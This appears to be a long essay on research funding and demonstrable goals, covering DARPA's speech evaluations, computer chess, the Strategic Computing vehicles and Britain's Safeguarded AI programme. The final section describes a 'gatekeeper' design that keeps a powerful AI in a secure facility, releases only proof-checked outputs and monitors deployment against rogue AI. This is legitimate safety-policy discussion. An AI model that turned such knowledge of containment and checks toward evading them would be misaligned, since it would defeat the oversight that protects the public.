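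DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984. In the meantime IBM and other companies kept the research going because they expected to sell the results. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research also persuaded DARPA to pay for a study of what the groups had achieved and where they had failed. Speech recognition research survived the gap fairly well, but research on a hard goal with no commercial use would have had fewer other sources of funding.

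### Shared annual evaluations

DARPA resumed large-scale speech funding as part of its Strategic Computing programme. This time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. DARPA began holding annual evaluations with the National Bureau of Standards, in which every group worked on the same task with the same test material. In one task, the Air Travel Information Service (ATIS), people asked a computer about flights between ten American cities, as if they were booking a trip.

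The organisers also learned to write better tests. Language Industry Monitor's *ARPA's Deep Pockets* (1993) describes a similar series of tests for programs that extract information from written messages. In 1987 six groups tried their systems on 12 messages, ten of which they had already seen, with no specific task or scoring procedure. Two years later their task was to fill in a template for each event. By 1991 the organisers had switched to news reports on terrorism in Latin America, added irrelevant reports that the systems had to reject, and automated part of the scoring.

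The evaluations attracted laboratories that did not need DARPA's money. IBM and AT&T took part voluntarily because their managers found the results useful, and groups from Cambridge and France also joined. The National Research Council reports that every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques and that these soon reached commercial products. A shared test was especially valuable in speech recognition because in 1976 groups could not tell whether a rival had a better method or an easier grammar.

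The National Research Council acknowledges that DARPA's evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches, and critics saw them as part of the agency's move away from basic research. At a 1992 workshop, an audience member suggested that frequent tests "may be encouraging researchers to hug the shore". Groups preparing for the tests needed an average of one person-year to adapt their programs to the 1991 news reports. Madeleine Bates of BBN said that much of the work behind the good ATIS scores was not portable to new applications.

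The best-known argument for this complaint came from within speech recognition. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argues that the usual practice of pursuing whatever reduces errors often suppresses innovation. Researchers had spent years tuning the leading systems, so any small change made them worse. Almost any sufficiently new idea would therefore raise the error rate at first, even if it eventually led to a better system. In one successful line of work he mentions, the rate once reached 130 per cent, which is possible because wrongly inserted words count as errors. The next year he published a journal article with Hermansky and Morgan (1996) under the same title.

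Suppose an established system gets 10 per cent of words wrong and improves by half a percentage point a year. A new approach starts at 20 per cent and improves by three points a year. It will lose the next three annual evaluations, draw level in the fourth and win every one after that. A funder who drops the weakest system each year will drop the new approach before it catches up. The HHMI investigators took about as long to pull ahead of similar scientists.

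But most ideas that raise the error rate are bad. A promising idea and a bad one can both score 20 per cent, and Bourlard's argument includes no rule for telling them apart. It would help to measure how quickly a new system improves and to test for the weakness it is meant to fix. An agency could also exempt some groups from the annual test for a few years. Remko Scha, a language researcher who had worked at BBN, proposed something like this in 1993. He praised DARPA for making researchers "put their money where their mouth is" but thought it might be time to leave them alone for five years or so.

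In practice the evaluations did not exclude unconventional work. In *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues describe a system that combined hidden Markov models with a neural network, which they presented as part of DARPA's own work on transcribing broadcast news. They combined some of their new features with conventional models, which is one way to enter an unfamiliar method in a competition without starting at the bottom of the rankings. Neural networks replaced most of the older technology in the 2010s. A shortage of data and computing power delayed this change, and annual testing may have too, but the historical record doesn't show how much each contributed.

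Narrowing is not always a mistake, either. George Doddington, who managed DARPA's spoken-language programme in the early 1990s, liked to provoke people by saying that purely statistical methods could process any text if they had an unlimited amount of it to learn from. This exasperated researchers who thought that progress required a better understanding of how people communicate. Today's language models have made his remark look much more reasonable. How people communicate remains a separate question, which a falling error rate could not answer.

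### Chess and the study of thinking

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended spending expensive computer time on chess by calling it the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use because it is easy to keep and study. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces what happened when the field took the comparison seriously. Chess had clear rules, clear results and many recorded games. It also had numerical ratings, so programmers could show how much a machine had improved. And because people associated chess with deep thought, a machine that played well would seem to have captured something important about the mind.

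The early researchers wanted more from a chess program than wins. Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw wrote in 1958 that a program should make good moves for the right reasons, because the purpose was to simulate human thought. In 1950, Claude Shannon had described two ways to write a chess program. The first, the minimax algorithm, examines all the plausible moves to a certain depth, scores the resulting positions and works backwards on the assumption that each player always picks the best move. The second follows only the most promising lines, as a strong human player does. Shannon preferred the second and expected the first to be slow and weak.

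He was wrong about minimax, which was easy to write, hard to break and stronger on every new generation of computers. A minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the American computer championship in 1973, and after that programmers almost completely abandoned the more selective approach. Meanwhile, researchers were finding that human players rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely mostly on recognising patterns. Programs were getting steadily better at chess while moving away from what chess skill was supposed to measure.

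IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) called the victory the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and "a major sporting event". He compared computer chess to what genetics would be if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing since 1910. They would have learned something, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". *Chess Match (11)* (Battles, 2010) quotes another version of the complaint, in which McCarthy blames commercial aims as well as competitive ones.

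Using chess to measure intelligence can run into the causal form of Goodhart's law. In people, skill at chess comes with planning and judgement, so a strong player probably has both. A machine that can search millions of positions doesn't need either, so researchers can make it stronger without learning much about them.

McCarthy still saw value in chess itself, and in a passage that the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces, he gives examples of what researchers had learned from the game away from tournaments. Barbara Liskov, for instance, showed that for certain endgames, chess books teach readers how to judge whether one position is an improvement on another, rather than a procedure for winning. McCarthy thought AI would need this kind of comparison. A program built to study it might never win a championship, so researchers who ranked work by tournament results would tend to overlook such a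 program.

It is harder to establish whether competition displaced such work. Ensmenger argues that chess and minimax came to dominate AI in this period and overshadowed other problems and methods. His evidence is stronger for computer chess itself, where the alternatives largely disappeared, than for AI as a whole. In the National Research Council's history of public funding, the money goes mainly to speech, robots, expert systems and similar projects, and chess is hardly mentioned. Many chess programmers were hobbyists, and one early program for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies. Most of these hobbyists would not otherwise have been studying human reasoning, so their work on chess did not take time away from the hard goal.

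Chess may even have helped the rest of the field. In the 1970s a critical British report by James Lighthill led to cuts in AI funding, and tournaments gave researchers a way to show consistent progress in public. Ensmenger considers this public progress valuable, though he does not trace any money from chess victories to other research.

He also concludes that chess never had the "second act" that fruit flies had in genetics, when researchers brought wild flies into the laboratory and began to study whole populations. He was writing before 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players. The Computer History Museum uses that victory to illustrate the rise of deep learning. DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi only by playing against itself. In a 2018 editorial, Kasparov wrote that AlphaZero showed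 chess was still "a laboratory of cognition". DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in computing.

AlphaZero is good evidence that work on games can teach AI something general, but it is weaker support for the decades of tournaments that McCarthy criticised. The advance came after researchers turned to Go, where each position offers so many moves that the methods behind Deep Blue were of little use. It also depended on neural networks and hardware that other fields had helped to develop. If the hard goal was to understand human thought, AlphaZero is only a partial success, because it still examined tens of thousands of positions a second.

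Go was a better target than chess because the known shortcut, minimax search, failed on it. Anyone choosing a demonstrable goal can ask whether it could be reached without progress on the hard one, but they may not recognize the shortcut in time. Shannon described minimax in detail in 1950 and did not expect it to win at chess.

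## DARPA's Strategic Computing programme and its two autonomous vehicles

DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing, a programme with a much wider aim. Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), puts the extra spending at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its funding before it was finished, so it is not an official account, though it is not fully independent of the agency either.

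The Strategic Computing programme's hard goal was to build computers that could see, reason and understand language, which nobody knew how to do. Its founders paired this goal with a promise to demonstrate three military systems, including a self-driving vehicle, by set dates. DARPA also funded a second self-driving vehicle, with far fewer deadlines, so that researchers could test new methods. The two projects worked on much the same problem at the same time, so comparing them is unusually useful for judging how demonstrations affect research.

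### How the pairing came about

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1979, wanted money for basic research. He thought that microchips, computer design and AI were about to advance quickly. In September 1982 he proposed a six-year programme costing between $648 million and $730 million, and he left most military uses to a later programme. Kahn liked to compare research to sending out the explorers Lewis and Clark, which would have been unnecessary if anyone could have described in advance what they would find.

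Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, liked the plan but doubted he could win support for it. He had privately sounded out influential members of Congress and their aides, who were friendly but advised him to come back with a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Cooper therefore asked Kahn for military applications, dates and measures of progress. They settled on three applications: the Pilot's Associate, which would advise a fighter pilot during a mission; a battle management system for naval commanders; and the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which would scout for the army. Even so, the May 1983 draft gave applications only $130.5 million of the $689 million for the first phase.

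That draft contained two diagrams of the programme. Kahn drew a pyramid, with research on chips at the bottom supporting new computers, then AI, then whatever uses might follow. The next page had a time line leading to demonstrations. Researchers could take the pyramid as the real plan, and Congress the time line. Roland and Shiman argue that the two were incompatible. One conflict appeared almost at once, because the applications needed results from research that was only just starting. Cooper could hardly ask Congress to wait several years for the applications, which it had been most eager to see, so he started everything together and expected the applications to drive the research.

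The pairing brought money to hard problems such as computer vision. In 1983, no machine could reliably recognise what was in front of it outdoors. DARPA had funded computer vision research since the mid-1970s under the name Image Understanding. The Good Science Project, a science-policy organisation whose account draws heavily on Roland and Shiman, reports that the Image Understanding budget rose from its usual $2–3 million a year to $8–9 million when Strategic Computing began.

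Some of this increase would probably have come anyway. Defence spending was rising fast under President Reagan, a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers had alarmed Washington, and Kahn had already raised his office's budget to $82 million by 1982. But the advice Cooper received in Congress suggests that a request of this size would have done badly without applications. Even if only half of the increase came from the pairing, that half was about as much each year as vision research's whole previous budget.

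### The demonstration vehicle

Clinton Kelly, a DARPA manager with a background in robotics, took charge of the land vehicle. He wanted milestones hard enough to force progress in vision research. He and Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. Kelly found the answers far too cautious and, as he later put it, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly still thought too easy and the researchers too hard.

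In August 1984 DARPA awarded the main contract, worth $10.6 million over 42 months, to the aerospace company Martin Marietta. Martin had experience with large engineering projects and remotely operated vehicles but was not a leader in AI. The University of Maryland would supply the first vision software, and other research groups would provide better software later.

Late in 1984 DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one in the original schedule. Roland and Shiman suggest that the agency may have wanted something to show during the congressional budget hearings. Many of the vision groups did not yet have contracts. MIT's arrived in August 1985, three months after the vehicle's first public run.

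With so little time, Martin bought most of its parts off the shelf. It mounted a fibreglass shell, ten feet high and fourteen feet long, on an eight-wheeled chassis and put a video camera at the front. The vehicle followed a road by repeating three steps:

- Vision software found the edges of the road in an image, calculated the centre line and plotted it on a three-dimensional grid.
- Reasoning software compared this grid with earlier ones. If the new grid looked unreliable, the software substituted one based on stored data.
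- Control software compared the vehicle's actual position with the planned path and corrected the steering and speed.

The vehicle moved faster than its computers could process the images, so its path was always partly a guess. For the first demonstration, DARPA allowed it to drive without the vision system up to a quarter of the time.

In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of Martin's test road near Denver in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. It drove 870 metres, about 85 per cent of the distance, under visual control. DARPA claimed the vehicle was 100 times as fast as any earlier autonomous vehicle. In November the vehicle had to reach 10 kilometres an hour on a straight road, take a sharp bend at 3 kilometres an hour, stop at a T-junction, turn round and drive back. This time DARPA allowed no substitute for the vision system. Martin added a laser range finder and a stored map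 of the roads, and the vehicle passed again.

These results made the vision system look more dependable than it was. Its performance changed from day to day with the light. Shadows, patches of new asphalt, dirt on the road and the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the road interfered with it. Maryland wrote four road-following programs. The first worked in the laboratory but not on the road, the second assumed that the ground was flat, and the third could handle hills but not bends. The fourth handled both, but it was too slow to use on the vehicle's computers.

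Martin had little time to study these failures. In December 1985 DARPA added a yearly preview of the technology for the next full demonstration, and Kelly invited reporters to watch the vehicle run. Preparations for the June 1986 demonstration began the previous December. Martin made more than 400 test runs in the last two months, and the vehicle's engine wore out before the end of the year.

Martin's engineers had already concluded from the first demonstration that "too much time was wasted doing things not appropriate to proof of concept", and they increasingly worked on whatever the next milestone required. The obstacle-avoidance software, for example, worked on the demonstration road, but the company that wrote it could not test it in a car park because it worked only on roads. Anyone who saw the vehicle steer round an obstacle would naturally have credited it with a more general ability.

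DARPA had also wanted the vehicle to serve as a test bed where vision researchers from other institutions could try their programs outdoors. Martin announced a plan for this in April 1985, with a scientific committee to oversee the experiments. But an experiment took a long time to set up and might contribute nothing to the next demonstration. Martin's computers did not run Unix, the operating system that academics used, and the company had no connection to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Researchers would have had to travel to Denver and adapt their software there.

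The speed targets did further damage, because some research, such as work on dividing an image into meaningful parts, was best done slowly. Charles Thorpe, who led the road-following work at Carnegie Mellon University, feared that the programme's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

The vehicle improved. In the summer of 1987 a team from Hughes, another contractor, used it to test planning software, and the vehicle drove across open country on a route it had selected from map and sensor data, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks. In the demonstration that November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour, above the required 10. The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's work but called the project "too much demo-driven". He thought the company spent much of its effort "shopping"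 for existing techniques to assemble for a demonstration.

DARPA then dropped the milestones and turned the vehicle into a full-time test bed, but few researchers came to use it. Many preferred to collect images from its sensors and take them back to their own laboratories. Some had perhaps made other arrangements by then, but the demonstrations were evidently not the only thing that had kept researchers away. The inconvenient site and a lack of interest in practical driving evidently mattered too.

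The test bed would have cost $3–4 million a year, and the army had never asked for a robot vehicle. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

### The research vehicle

When Ohlander planned the vision research contracts in 1984, before Martin had demonstrated anything, he included a smaller vehicle for testing new methods because he doubted that a contractor with public deadlines would find time to run experimental software. He also admitted to "a hankering" to see what a university could do with much less money. His plan assigned the demonstrations and the research to different groups, which is the multitask model's prescription for strongly competing tasks.

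The contract went to Carnegie Mellon, which already had two robot vehicles. In October 1984 its researchers began with Terregator, a six-wheeled machine linked by radio to a computer in the laboratory. They had some of the same problems as Martin. Terregator's software sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, and the researchers had to mark the edges of paths in a local park with masking tape.

In May 1985 Carnegie Mellon's researchers proposed a larger vehicle, later called Navlab. It was a Chevrolet van with room for the sensors, the computers and several graduate students, who could find and correct faults during a run. In early tests Navlab moved at ten centimetres a second, about a tenth of the speed of Martin's vehicle in its first demonstration, and would have failed all of Martin's milestones. The researchers wanted an accurate method first and expected faster computers later.

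Carnegie Mellon had offered to build two vans for less than $1.2 million, with an option to build three more for other research groups at $265,000 each. Kelly resisted the proposal because extra vehicles might take money and attention from his own. A budget crisis in 1986 cut the order to a single van, while Martin's demonstrations continued. This is an example of the weakness of separate teams described earlier.

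Navlab nevertheless led to important work. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student on the project, described ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer from about 1,200 simulated road images. Earlier systems had used hand-written procedures to find a road's edges or colour. ALVINN at first performed only about as well as these systems. But Thorpe recalled, in an interview quoted by the Good Science Project, that by 1990 Pomerleau was ready to take it onto the Pennsylvania Turnpike, a major toll road. In 1995 a later system, RALPH, drove a Navlab vehicle for 98 per cent of the way from Washington to San Diego. RALPH combined part of ALVINN's approach with an explicit model of the road.

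Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks. Its managers therefore could not have written a sensible milestone for ALVINN in 1984. Navlab gave a student a vehicle on which to try the idea.

### How fair the comparison is

Roland and Shiman conclude that Martin's vehicle stifled new technology instead of advancing it. Navlab's record supports them less than it seems to, because the two projects differed in much more than their deadlines. Carnegie Mellon had worked on computer vision for years, while Martin was new to it. Navlab also had seven more years after DARPA cancelled Martin's vehicle, and it achieved its best results in that period, when computers improved greatly.

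Navlab is also the best-known success among the eleven projects in Ohlander's vision programme. DARPA had asked Carnegie Mellon to combine the other groups' software into one system. Researchers there found that the programs were hard to fit together and often failed outside the laboratory, so they wrote what they needed themselves. Very little of the other groups' work reached a vehicle, which suggests that freedom from public demonstrations was not enough to make research useful.

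Navlab had some demonstrable goals of its own. Every group in the vision programme had two years to produce working software, after which DARPA could drop the group, and Carnegie Mellon showed officials a road-following system in November 1986. In the 1990s a DARPA manager funded a second Navlab, a converted army vehicle. The manager's programmes for unmanned vehicles also relied on demonstrations. By then the army wanted the technology and helped to pay for it.

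Martin's vehicle may have protected Navlab. While Congress and the press watched the demonstrations in Denver, Carnegie Mellon could try risky designs with little publicity if they failed. Some people in DARPA's computing office saw this as an advantage at the time. Carnegie Mellon also sent Martin software for planning routes and detecting obstacles, so the two projects were never entirely separate.

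The Good Science Project views the land vehicle more favourably, arguing that it pulled vision research towards practical problems. Work on real roads did teach both teams things they had not learned in the laboratory, including that no single vision program could handle every kind of road. But Carnegie Mellon learned this in a park, with a much cheaper vehicle. The benefit came from testing outdoors, which did not require a timetable of public demonstrations.

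The best evidence of crowding out comes from Martin's own project. The company had a vehicle, a large budget and a plan to test other people's research, but the demonstrations took up nearly all of its time. Vision research as a whole lost less. The field lost a test bed it might not have used much anyway, and it gained several million dollars a year that Congress might not have provided for the pyramid alone.

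### The navy's system and the air force's

The Battle Management project shows what a demonstrable goal can achieve when the user wants it and the technology is nearly ready. Its larger part was five expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) for the Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor. DARPA and the navy set up a test bed in a room near the operations centre. It received the same data as the headquarters but was isolated so that mistakes could not affect real ships. Experienced officers used each version and told the developers what to change.

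The computers arrived in 1985. The first expert system, which tracked the readiness of the fleet and helped decide which ships to send where, began testing in June 1986. By 1987, according to the Good Science Project, the system could cut 15 hours of work to as little as 90 minutes.

This measure was hard to satisfy without doing something useful, because the officers who judged the system needed it themselves and it ran on the data they used. Martin's engineers could pass a milestone with software that failed in a car park, but a planning program that worked only on prepared examples would soon have failed in use at Pearl Harbor.

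By about 1991 it was clear that the Pilot's Associate would not reach the cockpit, despite strong support from the air force, its intended user. The two main contractors had agreed to cover half of the costs because they hoped to win a later contract for a new fighter aircraft. In a simulation in March 1988, one version identified a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, but its developers expected faster computers to solve that. More seriously, the software could not do some essential tasks, such as recognising certain manoeuvres and predicting the resulting positions. The early demonstrations had done little to solve these problems.

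Battle Management was an excellent fallback, but it did much less to advance machine intelligence. The contractors never produced the general-purpose expert system, adaptable to any subject, that the programme's founders had hoped for. In 1993 Frederick Hayes-Roth, a prominent developer of expert systems, wrote that the current generation of these systems had "no hope" of producing a robust, general intelligence like a person's. Allen Newell had helped to develop ZOG, the forerunner of the navy's shipboard system, and when a colleague asked him how much AI it contained, he answered "none".

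Language research gained more. By 1986, a system that let naval staff type questions in ordinary English had a vocabulary of almost 5,000 words. Roland and Shiman also count speech recognition among the few lines of research that met their targets and led to an application. In language research, the applications and the hard goal needed many of the same things, so work on one was more likely to help the other.

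### Looser and tighter control at DARPA

Strategic Computing was a compromise between two ways of running DARPA, and the agency has moved back and forth between them. Newell recalled that in the 1960s the agency asked no questions about how Carnegie Mellon spent its money. The Mansfield Amendment ended that period. Congress repealed the amendment after a year, but the Defense Department kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

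Besides the extra reporting, Lawrence Roberts remembered adding development work to make the whole budget easier to defend. Part of the change was in the wording. Roberts said his office's submissions to Congress on AI emphasised possible uses over theory, and the office sometimes rewrote universities' budget requests in terms Congress wanted to hear. A demonstrable goal that exists mainly in budget documents won't divert much effort or provide much feedback.

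George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, made the demands harder to satisfy on paper. He asked six questions about every proposal, including what its milestones and "mid-term exams" would be and how he would know it was making progress. A group of AI researchers told him that his job was to give money to good people and not ask questions, a view he called irresponsible. He sharply cut speech research on the grounds that it had missed its benchmarks. Basic research fell from about 60 per cent of the computing office's spending at the start of the decade to about 40 per cent under Heilmeier.

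Kahn's work on computer networks did well under the same questions because the networks visibly worked and the armed forces could use them. AI researchers found it much harder to say what progress would look like. Roland and Shiman report that Heilmeier's methods forced some useful reforms on the field, so the episode was not a complete loss. Kahn began to restore basic research when he took over the computing office in 1979.

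Computer scientists made similar complaints about Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing on the dispute, includes DARPA's own figures. DARPA's spending on computer science rose from $546 million in 2001 to $583 million in 2004, but the part that went to universities fell from $214 million to $123 million. DARPA was also reviewing projects every 12 to 18 months to decide whether to continue them.

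The senior computer scientists Edward Lazowska and David Patterson argued that such reviews discouraged university researchers from taking part. John McCarthy said that American computing had benefited more from longer-term work "than from the deliverables". The Computing Research Association cites a warning that DARPA's withdrawal had left no part of the government able to lead, especially on the most revolutionary research.

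DARPA replied that it had always supported both short and long projects. It said that more of its computing research was now secret, and that universities generally do not do secret work. Congress had also closed a programme on terrorist threats that included about $11 million for universities. Above all, several lines of work had moved from research to product development, which companies were better placed to do. A spokeswoman added that terrorism and the war in Iraq justified more "quick reaction" projects. Kahn, who had once resisted Cooper's dates and applications, defended the agency, saying that people thought it should stay the same "but times have changed".

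This answer is partly convincing. University funding can fall without a fall in work on hard problems, and milestones had nothing to do with the programme that Congress closed. But that programme and the growth of secrecy in cyber security account for only about $27 million of the $91 million that universities lost. Secrecy in other fields probably explains some of the rest.

DARPA cut university funding for intelligent software from about $28 million to about $8 million because it believed the work had gone beyond fundamental research. Computer scientists replied that other fundamental questions remained. In this case, demonstrable progress became a reason to spend the money on products instead of on the next hard problem.

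In 2003 Tether had told the same committee that DARPA was "more idea limited right now than we are funding limited", and indicated that it relied on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research, for ideas. An agency can reasonably concentrate on demonstrable goals if another agency funds work on the hard ones. But applications to the NSF's computing division more than doubled between 2000 and 2004, partly because universities had hired more computer scientists, and by 2004 the division could fund only 16 per cent of applications.

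## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs its programmes much as DARPA does. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), directors usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two, and redirect work where they think it necessary. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme hedged by pairing a very ambitious goal in AI safety with practical uses such as balancing an electricity grid. In 2025 its director dropped a central part of the plan because he expected AI companies to do much of that work anyway.

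### Proofs instead of tests

Dalrymple (2024), the programme's first director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. His starting point was that a finite set of test questions can reveal a problem with an AI, but a clean result gives little assurance about questions nobody asked. He wanted a guarantee that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a chosen limit in every situation within a defined range, even if that range contains infinitely many situations.

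He called the arrangement that would provide this guarantee a gatekeeper. It needs three things:

- A world model describes mathematically the part of the world that the AI system will affect and how it can change. AI assistants help experts write the model, and people audit every revision.
- A specification uses the terms of the model to define what must not happen. In one of Dalrymple's examples, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system harms someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing.
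- A proof checker examines a certificate, which is a detailed argument that the system meets the specification. Finding the argument may take a very powerful AI, but the checker can be simple enough for people to verify it themselves.

Suppose a grid operator wants an AI to decide when to charge and discharge its batteries. The world model would describe how demand, wind and equipment failures can vary, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout. A powerful AI in a secure facility would train a controller and search for a proof that the controller stays within that limit in every case the model allows. If the checker accepted the proof, the operator would install the controller, while the powerful AI stayed in the facility. Monitoring software would keep comparing the real grid with the model, and a simpler backup controller could take over when a planned action failed its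 safety check.

This arrangement makes the powerful AI's alignment matter less, because nobody uses its output without a proof. But the proof applies only to the experts' model of the grid, so if they overlook a way the grid can fail, the checker will accept a controller that fails in that way. In terms of Goodhart's law, the checker removes nearly all of the error between the proof and the specification, but none of the error between the specification and what people want.

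Dalrymple's ultimate aim was political as well as technical. He hoped to build a scientific consensus that the world could use its most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees, and eventually use those systems to defend against rogue AI. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he found that rival players could agree to this if it took less than 15 years and if the restricted AI earned more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI would earn. The practical uses therefore had a second purpose, which was to show that safe AI would be profitable.

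### Tools, machine learning and applications

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each intended to answer a different objection:

- **Tools.** Sceptics doubt that anyone can define formally what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, according to the project list in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, to develop a common language for models, specifications and proofs. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* gives a further £14.2 million for the software and its user interfaces.
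- **Machine learning.** Even with a good specification, an AI system that provably meets it might be too expensive to compete. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to address this.
- **Applications.** Even if such systems existed, companies might prefer ordinary AI. In the 2024 call for application teams, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the agency offered £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects. It planned to follow this with about £8.4 million for the best two to four.

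Dalrymple wrote that success in any one area would make the programme valuable, and that success in all three would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". This gives the hedge several fallbacks. For example, a good modelling language would be useful to engineers even if nobody built a gatekeeper.

ARIA had intended to start the applications last, but after public comments on the plan it moved them forward so that they could also inform the design of the tools. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that ARIA funded nine teams. One of them interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

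ARIA chose these uses partly because they avoided the hardest problem. It asked for systems that scientists already understood in principle, where the main difficulty was "a lot of moving parts", and ruled out systems too sensitive to small changes for anyone to predict. That was sensible for a four-year programme. But a guarantee about advanced AI in general might need a model of how people respond to persuasion, or of how a new pathogen spreads. A successful grid controller would be good evidence that the method works when experts can write the world model, but much weaker evidence that they can write one for persuasion or a new pathogen.

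### The end of the machine-learning grant

In April 2025, ARIA invited teams to prepare for the £18 million grant. Its call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), listed four objectives for the winner: helping experts write world models, reasoning efficiently about those models, verifying that a plan is safe, and training AI systems to perform well within the guarantees. ARIA also warned that it might fund nobody. The full call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), followed in June with a deadline of 1 October. It asked for up to 10 pages on technical questions and up to 40 on matters such as governance, security and long-term funding.

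ARIA never awarded the grant. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He thought ARIA would probably select no team, and he expected many of the capabilities it wanted "to come online soon by default". When he mentioned this to the agency's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible so close to the deadline. The decision therefore probably came some weeks before the interview.

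He decided instead to broaden the tools to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well as the control of physical systems. His leading idea for a proof of concept was a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet, which power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly use in place of dedicated wires.

ARIA then changed the applications area, announcing on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it would not hold the second round for physical systems and would concentrate on cybersecurity. The existing pilots would run to completion, and a few might receive extensions. By the end of April 2026, Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he had become a technical adviser.

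In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity in a new funding call (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2026). Three to six teams would build important security software and prove its main properties, using AI for much of the work. They would work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one for an independent team to attack the result, and one to review it and choose the next target. In early December 2026 the programme's funding page still invited applications, and ARIA had not yet named the winners.

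### Testing the forecast

Dalrymple was right about proofs. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 per cent of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with computer-checkable proof code. About a year after he dropped the grant, OpenAI was producing formal proofs in research mathematics on a scale that a new non-profit with £18 million could hardly have matched.

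ARIA's 2026 call cites some existing evidence for software, a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 tasks in which language models received a specification and had to write a program with a proof that it was correct. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in one programming language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in Lean, the proof language in the Xena Project's title. These success rates are not comparable with the 45 per cent, which is a share of papers, but both suggest that searching for proofs no longer needed a special public programme.

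Proof search was only part of the grant's purpose. Mathematicians usually start with a precise statement, but before an AI can prove anything about a power grid, somebody has to work out what the grid can do. The mathematics results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI models can help experts write accurate world models, and even weaker evidence about training a controller that is both efficient and provably safe. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to get better at mathematics and code, but perhaps not to produce guarantees for a grid operator.

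In its June call, ARIA asked applicants to measure what existing tools could do on each of the four objectives and to predict progress over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. A small contract for those measurements could have shown which objectives the companies were likely to reach. Dalrymple instead relied mainly on a general trend in AI capabilities, which predicted progress on some objectives better than on others.

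The grant would also have created an institution with strong security and a board whose sole duty was to the public. ARIA considered this necessary because the same techniques could help someone misuse AI. Neither better models from private companies nor anything in the revised plan replaces such an institution.

ARIA explained that faster progress had also falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The gatekeeper was supposed to keep powerful models in secure facilities and release only what they had been proved to do safely. If people can use such models directly, a gatekeeper protects only those who choose to have one. This removed much of the strategic reason for wanting proofs, even though the same progress had made them easier to produce.

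### What survived from the original goal

The revised thesis of May 2026, by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, keeps much of the science and gives up most of the strategy.

| Part of the plan | Dalrymple, 2024 | Ammann, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common language for models, specifications and proofs | Central | Central, for a wider range of systems |
| Small, trusted proof checker | Central | Central, redesigned for many AI agents working at once |
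| Public deliberation about acceptable risks | Included | Included |
| Training AI systems that are provably safe | Planned £18 million grant | No separate area, though the tools must still handle such systems |
| First demonstrations | Physical systems such as grids | Security software, with physical systems later |
| Agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Ultimate aim | Less likely, so the aim is now a more resilient society |

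Some of the technical requirements have barely changed. Both directors want a language that can describe systems with infinitely many states and handle known probabilities together with uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the theory behind modern databases, which dates from 1970. This is still a hard goal with no reliable method. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least eleven of the 22 theory projects as active in September 2026 and at least seven as closed, though the closed projects may simply have finished.

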